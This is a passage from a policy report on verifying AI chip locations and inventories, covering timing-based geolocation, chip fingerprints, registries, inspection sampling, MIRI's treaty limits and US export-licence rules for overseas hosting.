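Internet addresses are even easier to manipulate. Commercial databases match addresses to places, but a user can borrow an address in another country by routing traffic through a proxy or a virtual private network. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, treats such spoofing as easy. Timing checks resist it because the proxy doesn't remove the delay caused by distance. If a chip in China answered a query from Singapore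 through a proxy in Johor, it would show a Malaysian address, but the delay would still be at least 13 ms.

Satellite positions and addresses have some value as supporting evidence. According to IAPS's 2024 paper, they are probably good enough for a company that is very worried about getting caught, but not for an owner with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

### From the H100 prototype to Nvidia's software

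Developers have already tried delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. IAPS's 2026 report calls this prototype rudimentary, and according to Transformer it used Google Cloud servers as landmarks. The prototype shows that chips on the market can identify themselves and take part in a timed exchange without new hardware. It is much weaker evidence of how the method would perform against a state or a well-funded smuggler.

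Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built its own software that could indicate the country where a chip was operating. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, described it as software that customers could choose to install. It uses the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip works on it and include the keys for attestation. According to IAPS's 2026 report, the software estimates location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs.

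Nvidia's announcement presented the software mainly as a way for data centres to monitor performance, temperature and power use. In May 2026, Nvidia made it generally available, free of charge, as Fleet Intelligence for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). However, the location feature would reportedly start with Blackwell chips, according to IAPS's 2026 report. The prototype worked on H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, so any such restriction would probably come from Nvidia's tool, not the chips.

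Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and the American export-control agency uses its records in audits, as Stanciuc reported. If the Johor operator were a real company renting out Nvidia chips, it would fall under the requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

It is unclear how well the tool would catch smugglers. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that when MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about this in October, the company did not answer directly and said diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. That reply is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's middle estimate, in which smuggled chips supply roughly a third of China's computing power.

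Two unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say that Google's parent, Alphabet, uses tracking similar to Nvidia's to protect its own AI chips from theft. That would be an easier task, because Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to fake their location.

### What it would cost

IAPS's 2024 paper estimated that a purely software-based scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its 2026 report allows that much for developing the chip's firmware (its low-level software) alone. It adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each. Renting existing cloud servers, as the developers of the H100 prototype did, might reduce the landmark cost.

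The landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year if spread over the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers, which is very little for processors that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. This estimate excludes the cost of staff to investigate suspicious readings and of replacing the scheme if smugglers learned to defeat it. CSET is more reserved than IAPS. It considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and believes that the shortcomings of location verification have had too little attention.

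### "Potentially infeasible" or "of course we can do this"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny.

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia took a different view in private. When technical safeguards came up in discussions, he said, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Bot Mutiny notes that this is one lawmaker's account, that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

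Foster has an interest in the bill, but other evidence supports his view. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Independent experts also agreed with Foster in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Nvidia has since released such a tool and decided to make some customers use it, so it is hard to argue that the basic function is infeasible.

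The objection that the technology is untested is stronger. Trade associations want it validated at global scale before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide the test. That criticism is fair, although Fleet Intelligence may now offer a way out by showing how often honest customers trigger false alarms. Finding out whether it can withstand dishonest customers requires people who try to break it.

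Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for an independent team to attack the company's own system on two servers with eight H100s each, and to publish the results even if they are bad. The attacks would target three claims, including where the computing takes place. The test would be much smaller than a global deployment, but a failure would still be useful to know about.

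Hoefer raises a different objection about scale, that chips sit inside servers in infrastructure outsiders cannot see into. Timing avoids part of this problem because the verifier needs a reply from the chip but no knowledge of the building. The operator still has to cooperate, and somebody has to follow up when a chip stops replying.

People also disagree about how long the work would take. The bill would allow 180 days, according to Transformer. Some critics consider this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, while one IAPS estimate is as short as six months. The time needed depends mostly on whether the keys already inside the chips are good enough. If they are, the manufacturer needs a software update and some servers. Otherwise, better protection has to wait for new chips, and the old ones will stay in use for years.

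### Recognising a chip by its physical fingerprint

The keys matter because timing can only locate whatever holds the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to resist advanced attackers with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might be able to read the key with a laser microscope or focused ion beam. Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying a chip by small physical differences from manufacturing.

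The test makes parts of the chip race one another. Each part tries to add one to a shared counter and records the number it reads. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so the list of numbers serves as a fingerprint. A starting value, or seed, changes the race, so an operator cannot simply store one fingerprint and send it again. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint.

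Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200 chips, running each of two seeds ten times per chip, for 480 runs in all. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

The result is promising for such a simple test, but 24 chips is a very small sample. With an error rate of 1.2%, each round of single-run checks on the Johor cluster's 10,000 chips would misidentify about 120 of them. The rate would probably be higher, because each fingerprint would be compared with 10,000 candidates instead of 24. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more recordings per chip. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after transport, after a restart or at different temperatures.

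Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long as the 3 ms reply in the Johor example. If the run time varied by 0.1%, the uncertainty would be 2.9 ms, or 290 km by fibre. An operator who made the test run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, farther than from Singapore to mainland China. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and the risk that an attacker might learn to simulate the chip. The verifier could time a quick signed ping and ask for the fingerprint separately, but the evidence of location would then depend on the key again.

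Alpay and Alpay use another fingerprint, a map of how long each part of the chip takes to reach different areas of memory. The map was extremely stable during six hours of heavy use, and it separated two chips perfectly. But the chips were different models, so the test does not show that the map can tell apart two chips of the same model, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge. They argue that the map would expose a relay because a substitute chip could not reproduce it. That seems too optimistic if the map never changes, because an operator could copy it once and have any computer send it. Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent this attack.

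Fingerprints are therefore not ready to replace keys, but they might already be useful as a second check during an inspection, when the answer doesn't have to be timed to the millisecond.

### Signatures that can be replaced

Even if nobody can extract a chip's key, a weakness in the mathematics behind it could let an attacker forge the chip's signature. This would have the same effect as stealing the key, but it could work for every chip of that type and wouldn't require opening a server.

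This is a good reason to build location schemes whose signature method can be replaced. The landmarks need the same precaution because they sign the measurements they share.

Landmarks are ordinary computers, so their operators can update them. Chips are harder to update because the manufacturer may have built the signature method into the hardware. If a software update can add a new method, the chip also needs a new key, and it would normally use the old key to prove that the new one belongs to it. That proof is trustworthy only while the old method is secure. Once the old method is broken, somebody might have to visit Johor and register 10,000 chips again by hand, unless the manufacturer recorded reliable fingerprints of the chips before selling them.

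## How would anyone know that no chips are missing?

Checking the locations of listed chips cannot reveal unlisted ones, such as the extra 2,000 that the owner of the hypothetical Johor cluster might have bought through a reseller. To find those, the verifier must learn from another source how many chips exist, or search undeclared sites.

### A record from factory to scrapyard

A chip registry records each chip's identity, owner and permitted location. Whether the registry is complete depends largely on who makes the first entry. An owner who wants to hide chips will leave them out of a registry that relies on owners' declarations. If registration starts at the factory, each chip is recorded before anyone buys it, and somebody has to account for it afterwards.

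MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require an international technical body to track each new chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Governments would have 120 days to register existing clusters, listing the type, number, location and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction, so an owner could not explain missing chips by saying they had been scrapped.

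With such a register, the basic check is a subtraction:

unaccounted for = made − (installed + in transit + in storage + certified as destroyed)

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, does something similar with nuclear material. Each facility submits an itemised list of its material, which the agency compares with its own inspection data to look for losses (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Chips should be easier to account for than uranium, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while powders and gases have to be measured, which introduces errors. Krawec nevertheless rates the feasibility of a hardware inventory for data centres as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand one.

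Chips are easiest to track at the factory, because few companies make them. The draft treaty points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Tracking gets harder after that, because a chip may pass from its designer to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. According to IAPS, neither Nvidia nor the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

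The American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), already holds licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are in the building now. Only data centres with a special pre-approved status have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. IAPS proposes that BIS build a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Ideally it would include chips that one foreign country re-exports to another, but IAPS doubts that every government would cooperate.

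### Chips the registry would miss

A registry that began tomorrow would omit every chip that manufacturers have already sold. MIRI reasonably rejects waiting for those chips to become a small share of the total as production grows, because a training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply they make up. Its draft calls for tracing older chips through several years of sales records, requiring owners to report them, and paying people to hand them over, with a lower price for broken ones.

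Chips still in crates can't answer a ping, so location checks can also miss them, and there can be very many. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which also cites Reuters. These devices can reveal that a shipment has been diverted, but a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the servers.

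No single company's or country's records cover every chip. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, so a registry of Nvidia chips alone would miss more than a third. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put Chinese production at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. A registry without China would therefore cover nearly all new chips, but MIRI's point about absolute numbers applies here too.

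Factory records can also name the wrong customer for a chip they otherwise describe accurately. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A registry would have recorded those chips on the day TSMC made them, but under the front companies' names.

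### Four ways to check the list

Once a list exists, someone has to compare it with the hardware. Inspectors can visit, cameras can monitor the room, an auditor can direct staff as they carry a camera around, or the authority can require the owner to send in particular chips at short notice.

| Method | What it proves | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The chips in the sample are in the building that day | High, since trained staff travel to each site | High, since outsiders walk the floor |
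| Fixed cameras | Nobody has removed hardware from the filmed area since installation | Moderate at first, then low | High during installation, then limited to the camera's view |
| Directed video tour | Staff could show the requested racks at that moment | Low | Moderate, since the auditor sees inside but stays outside |
| Short-notice return | The owner could deliver the requested chips within a day or two | Low for each chip, plus storage and trained staff at embassies | Moderate, since nobody enters but working chips go offline |

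IAPS rates on-site inspections and return requests as highly effective and the two video methods as moderately effective. Even a visit can fail. A 2026 American indictment alleges that people linked to the server maker Super Micro set up non-working replicas for inspectors to see in place of servers already in China. IAPS therefore advises inspectors to test that equipment works and to check labels for tampering. A better test would be to switch the chip on and have it sign a message, which a non-working replica could not do.

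AI can also now generate a convincing video feed of a full server room. IAPS proposes that auditors make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. For fixed cameras, it suggests hardware that signs its own footage, with each camera in view of another. Nuclear inspectors have also combined cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. Of the four methods, only fixed cameras show what happens between checks, which auditors using the other three can only infer.

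The most unusual idea is the return request, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. IAPS expects little disruption, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One study of 1,056 A100 and H100 accelerators found that operators replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be about 45 chips a year in Johor. The disruption would probably be greater in Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks, where removing one accelerator means taking out a tray that holds several.

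CSET, however, judged inspections by post insufficiently secure. The deadline does look generous, because a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, and a smuggler who could get one chip through customs might deliver it on time. IAPS would require a well-known courier, which makes this harder but does not rule out a handover in Malaysia. Returning a few chips that way is easy enough, but doing it every month, on demand, for chips in use in another country would be a serious nuisance.

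All four methods work much better when the owner gets no warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's March 2026 text allows "periodic" on-site audits as one of several ways to comply and does not require them to be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, because an owner with a week's notice could bring 100 chips back from almost anywhere. The same text gives the government up to a year to introduce the requirements, longer than the 180 days in earlier accounts of the bill. Congress is negotiating the bill's inclusion in the annual defence bill.

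### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 Johor chips, or 1%, are missing. That is close to the 114 that would use up the allowance of 1 million chip-hours a year in the earlier example. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips.

Each pick has about a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that all 300 do so is about 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The inspector therefore finds at least one absence with a probability of

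1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The exact figure is slightly higher, 95.3%, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice.

This is a very good return on checking 3% of the chips, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The list is complete. The calculation covers only the 10,000 chips on it.
- The inspector chooses at random, and the operator cannot predict or influence the choice.
- Nobody has time to bring chips back or move them from one rack to another during the visit.
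- The inspector always recognises a fake. If replicas fool the inspector half the time, the probability falls to 78%.
- The inspector picks individual chips from all over the building.

The last assumption matters because the missing chips could be concentrated in a few racks. If all 100 came from two of the 139 racks, a check of four whole racks chosen at random would have only about a 6% chance of including either one, even though it would cover almost as many chips (288) and be much more convenient.

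Chips can also be absent for legitimate reasons, so an absence is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. If about 45 chips a year go for repair or replacement and each is away for a month, an honest data centre will be missing about four on any given day. A sample of 300 would have more than a one-in-ten chance of including one of them. The inspector therefore needs repair records and should treat a single absence as a reason to count more chips.

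To detect smaller losses, an inspector must check many more chips. At a hub with 100,000 chips, an inspector who wants a 95% chance of detecting that 100 are missing must check about 2,950. For the same chance of detecting one missing chip, the inspector must check 95,000.

Return requests look weaker by this arithmetic. If BIS asked Johor for 45 chips a year, doubling the normal rate of replacement, it would have a 36% chance of discovering that 1% were missing. If half the chips were missing, five requests would give it a 97% chance of finding out. The method is well suited to catching a buyer who has resold most of a shipment, but not one who has resold a small share.

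### CSET's ten million scenarios

These figures help explain why CSET's simulation found that delay-based checks always matched or beat inspections in chips detected per dollar. A random sample of 300 chips in Johor would contain three of the 100 missing ones on average. Pings go to all 10,000 chips, and once the landmarks are running, each extra ping costs almost nothing.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that, for each scenario, CSET modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. A result that holds in every scenario is stronger than an average, which could hide many cases where inspections did better. But the 10 million scenarios all come from one model, so they are not independent tests. If the model underestimates how often smugglers defeat the pings, for example, it may do so in every scenario.

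The measure also favours pings over inspections. An inspector who finds three chips missing from a sample will probably order a full count and find the other 97, so a score based only on the sample would undervalue the visit. A count of diverted chips also omits other things an inspector might notice, such as a new cable between pods or a locked room full of unlisted hardware. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations, and that it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

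### How many chips have already gone missing?

Estimates of smuggling into China are the best available test of how well the present system keeps track of chips, and they vary widely. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 alone, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These two estimates are closer than they look, since a newer chip can count as more than one H100. MIRI's draft gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

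Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which sets a minimum. Any higher estimate comes from statistical models of undetected smuggling. Feldgoise compared the problem to an iceberg whose hidden part might be 50% or 90% of the whole, which would make the true total two or ten times what investigators have found.

Trade records are a partial check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion gap equals the price of about 100,000 chips. The gap is suggestive, but it is not a chip count, because two customs agencies can classify or value the same goods differently and servers contain other expensive parts. It also covers only one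 route. Kondi traced others, including purchases by universities, and examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny.

Nvidia's public position has changed too. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts two statements by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

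### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited the facilities it had declared. Iraq was also running a secret nuclear weapons programme, whose extent became clear only after the Gulf War. IAPS attributes the failure to detect it partly to the agency's early, heavy reliance on mechanical inspections of individual facilities. The inspectors could have done every inspection correctly and still missed the programme, because their job was to check what Iraq had declared.

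Afterwards the IAEA began to assess each country as a whole. According to Krawec, it now compares what the state reports, what inspectors find, and information from other sources, such as other governments, news reports and scientific papers. An internal database collects open sources twice a day, and analysts review the entries by hand. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI fairly soon, since they wouldn't need anyone's permission. It would be incomplete, but it could show, for instance, that a company had hired hundreds of data-centre technicians in a town with no declared data centre.

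Physical signs are useful for finding large sites. The draft treaty describes data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide, and says intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were less optimistic, putting the threshold at about 50,000. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat, but not what the electricity is used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. MIRI would send inspectors into aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power.

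Below that size, the physical signs grow weaker. MIRI is unsure whether anyone could reliably find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and thinks finding one may become quite difficult below 100. At that point the search depends on sales records, black-market informants and people who worked on the project. Cloud companies' billing records would help with rented machines, but Ansari points out that they don't cover chips a company runs on its own premises.

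### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

MIRI proposes leaving as few AI chips as possible unmonitored. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as inference on existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could secure them, while smaller clusters would move into shared facilities.

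Inspectors would start with the biggest clusters, reaching those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, and more than 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, would take two years. Because most chips are in a few large facilities, the early stages would cover most of the world's computing power.

MIRI chose a limit of 16 chips mainly because, under its assumptions, that many would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the size above which the draft bans training runs. A run that slow would be impractical, though not impossible. Sixteen chips also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, although MIRI says the limit might have to fall to eight.

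Against the largest models, the limit looks almost absurdly strict. A run of 5×10^26 operations is about the size of the biggest in late 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. If the chips achieve half their maximum speed (50% utilisation), the run takes

5×10^26 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25×10^10 seconds

or about 2,000 years. Using 8-bit numbers, which MIRI assumes for its own estimate, would roughly halve that. The chips would probably also have too little memory for a model of that size.

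But the limit applies to each facility, and an organisation could have many. The figures below use 16-bit precision and assume that the sites work together with no loss of efficiency, though slow connections between them would make this difficult.

| Sites with 16 chips each | Total chips | Time for 5×10^26 operations | Time for MIRI's limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,000 years | 4 years |
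| 100 | 1,600 | 20 years | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 2 years | 35 hours |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 10 weeks | 3.5 hours |

A hundred small sites could therefore break the treaty's limit in two weeks, with about $50 million worth of chips. To prevent this, MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. It also forbids owners to split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring. The scheme would be illegal under these rules but still hard to detect, since each site would draw only about as much power as 16 homes.

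Better training methods would also weaken the limit. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that would take 16 chips 2,000 years today would take them about eight years if it started five years from now. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research on training methods as well as chips, and restricting research is much more intrusive than counting hardware.

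The weak point of a network of small sites is probably procurement. Somebody has to buy 1,600 chips, find 100 buildings and pay people to maintain the machines, and any of those steps can leave a record or produce a whistleblower. Chips already smuggled out of the legal market leave far fewer records. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates for China is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill some 80,000 sites of 16 chips each.

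## What do today's overseas hosting deals require?

American export licences and a few larger deals built on them are the closest working examples of conditional hosting. They all attach conditions to accelerators abroad, but none creates an inference-only cluster or a jointly monitored hub.

### How a licence follows a chip abroad

American export law still applies to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States. An export takes the chip out of the country, a re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it a new user or use within the same foreign country. Each can require a licence from BIS, the American export-control agency. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC makes most advanced processors in Taiwan.

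Whether a step needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the use. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. (The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

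For the hypothetical Johor cluster, the rule works as follows:

- The American chipmaker needs a licence to ship the 10,000 accelerators, because the owner is Singaporean.
- If the owner later moves them to Thailand, that is a re-export and needs its own licence.
- If the owner sells half of them to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer and also needs a licence.
- If the owner's ultimate parent company were American, the shipment to Johor and the move to Thailand would not need a country licence, provided that the companies reported them. The sale to another Malaysian company still would, because the exemption depends on who receives the chips.

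In the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) describes these reports as monthly, with the first cycle starting on 1 December. The exemption treats an American headquarters as a sign that the owner can be trusted, which is partly reasonable because American prosecutors can reach the company's directors. But a thief or a dishonest employee in Johor can remove an American company's chips as easily as anyone else's.

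BIS grants a licence based on what the applicant has declared. It can refuse a licence, attach conditions and punish a breach, but a licence is not evidence that the chips stayed in Johor. BIS has to get that evidence from the owner, an inspection, a tip or a tracking tool.

The new rule also gives Malaysia, as the host, a reason to police the cluster, even if it has never signed an agreement to do so. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or penalties for the companies involved.

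### Trusted data centres and the limits on them

A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance, so suppliers don't need a licence for every shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this status to data centres in October 2024, with the stated aim of building "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers and security, and that the host country had to assure the American government that the technology would be safe.

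The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the programme much more detailed and split VEU status into two types. Companies from the United States and a list of close allies could obtain universal VEU status, which covered many countries, while national VEU status covered only one. A national VEU outside the allied countries also needed an arrangement between its government and the US government.

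The guidelines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued with the rule are the most complete published American terms for hosting AI chips abroad, though they are no longer a reliable guide to current law. To be eligible, a company could not have ties to foreign military and intelligence users that BIS restricts, or depend on advanced chips or network equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to report Chinese ownership stakes above 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.

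Approved companies had to count their chips every 1 February and 1 August. The count had to list the chips in each facility, including those delivered but not yet installed, and account for chips lost, damaged, moved or resold. This is similar to the subtraction a chip registry would allow, except that the owner supplied all the figures. Companies had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit the records and the buildings. For chips in transit, they had to keep a chain of custody, count the chips on arrival and report any theft within 30 days.

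This report assumed earlier that a verifier can lose track of 1 million chip-hours a year. With six months between counts, 228 chips that went missing just after one count would use up that whole allowance by the next. The audits might catch the loss sooner, but the guidelines set no schedule for them.

Limits on transfer were stricter. A company could not pass chips to anyone located or headquartered in China without permission. A universal VEU had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its status. American universal VEUs could place at most half of their computing power abroad. Those from allied countries could place at most a quarter outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there.

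The guidelines also restricted training but allowed inference, so they came closer to an inference-only promise than any other published American terms. Without permission, companies could not train the most advanced closed models (those trained with at least 10^26 operations) outside the allied countries. They could still sell access to finished models and rent out chips for inference.

But the guidelines allowed fine-tuning, as long as it used no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. For a model at the threshold, that is 2.5×10^25 operations. If the Johor chips were H100s running at half their maximum speed, the whole cluster could fine-tune one model for 58 days and stay within the limit. Training a new model of the forbidden size would take 231 days. An inspector who arrived on day 30 would find the cluster training in either case, and would have to use records to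 determine which kind of training it was.

The guidelines required logs of how customers used the machines, but did not cap the data passing between pods or require evidence that BIS could check without trusting the operator. Their security measures were more concrete. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each company's security every year, and each site needed either a permanent guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies also needed procedures to prevent seizure of the chips. If a company broke the terms, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide, and deny it more chips. These penalties are probably a stronger threat than a fine to a company that needs a new generation of accelerators every year or two.

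### What remains of the Diffusion Rule

Companies had until May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and the VEU guidelines still appeared in CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, last checked in August 2026. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. BIS states that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the guidelines are good evidence of what officials wanted but no evidence of how well the terms would have worked.

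Law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts that remain: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS removed most of the rest, including the controls on model weights and several licence exceptions.

The status of the VEU programme for data centres is less clear because the programme began before the Diffusion Rule, so repealing the rule could have restored the simpler October 2024 version. But Gayed reports that BIS removed the whole data-centre framework from the regulations. If that is right, the twice-yearly chip counts and the limit on advanced training are gone too, and BIS has no general replacement for either. It can still write similar terms into individual licences.

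### The Gulf partnerships

The largest planned projects of this kind are in the Gulf. In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of electrical capacity. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and American companies would run the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The same month, Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the state's investment fund, announced plans to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

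In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, either company's full allotment would draw 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned capacity in Abu Dhabi. BIS's ability to apply the terms at many times this scale therefore matters more than the terms for the first batch.

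The published safeguards are brief. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American ones, including protection against diversion. The department made the November approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. American operation of the campus is also a safeguard, because the companies holding the passwords are subject to American courts. It protects less against the host, which controls the land, the electricity and the border. It also may not cover the chips that G42 and Humain buy for themselves, so safeguarding those chips depends more on reporting.

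The announcements leave out most of what a verifier would want to know, including how often anyone counts the chips, whether American inspectors can arrive without notice, which customers are excluded, whether large training runs are allowed, and what happens after a breach. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, which protects business secrets and perhaps some security details. But it also means that nobody outside the deals can tell how good the safeguards are, so other governments can't judge whether the Gulf terms would be a good model for their own deals.

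### H200 chips in China: the right place, but which users?

The sale of Nvidia's H200 to China reverses the usual problem. The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to send such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

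An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before shipment. For any given product, an exporter may send China no more than half the computing power it sells to American customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, and the chips must not go to military users.

BIS can check the first two conditions from test results and sales records before the chips leave. The other two concern what happens inside China, and location evidence does little to verify them. A timed reply could prove that an H200 is near Shenzhen, where it is allowed to be, but the reply would look the same whether the chip was recommending videos or designing weapons. To learn more, American officials would need to enter the building or see the customer records, and China would have to agree.

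This is a fairly good argument for hosting chips rather than selling them. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor and breaks the terms, the operator can cut off its access the same day. If the company owns the chips and keeps them in China, BIS can refuse the next shipment but has no practical way to recover chips already shipped. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which indicates how much hardware could be involved.

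### Renting what one cannot buy

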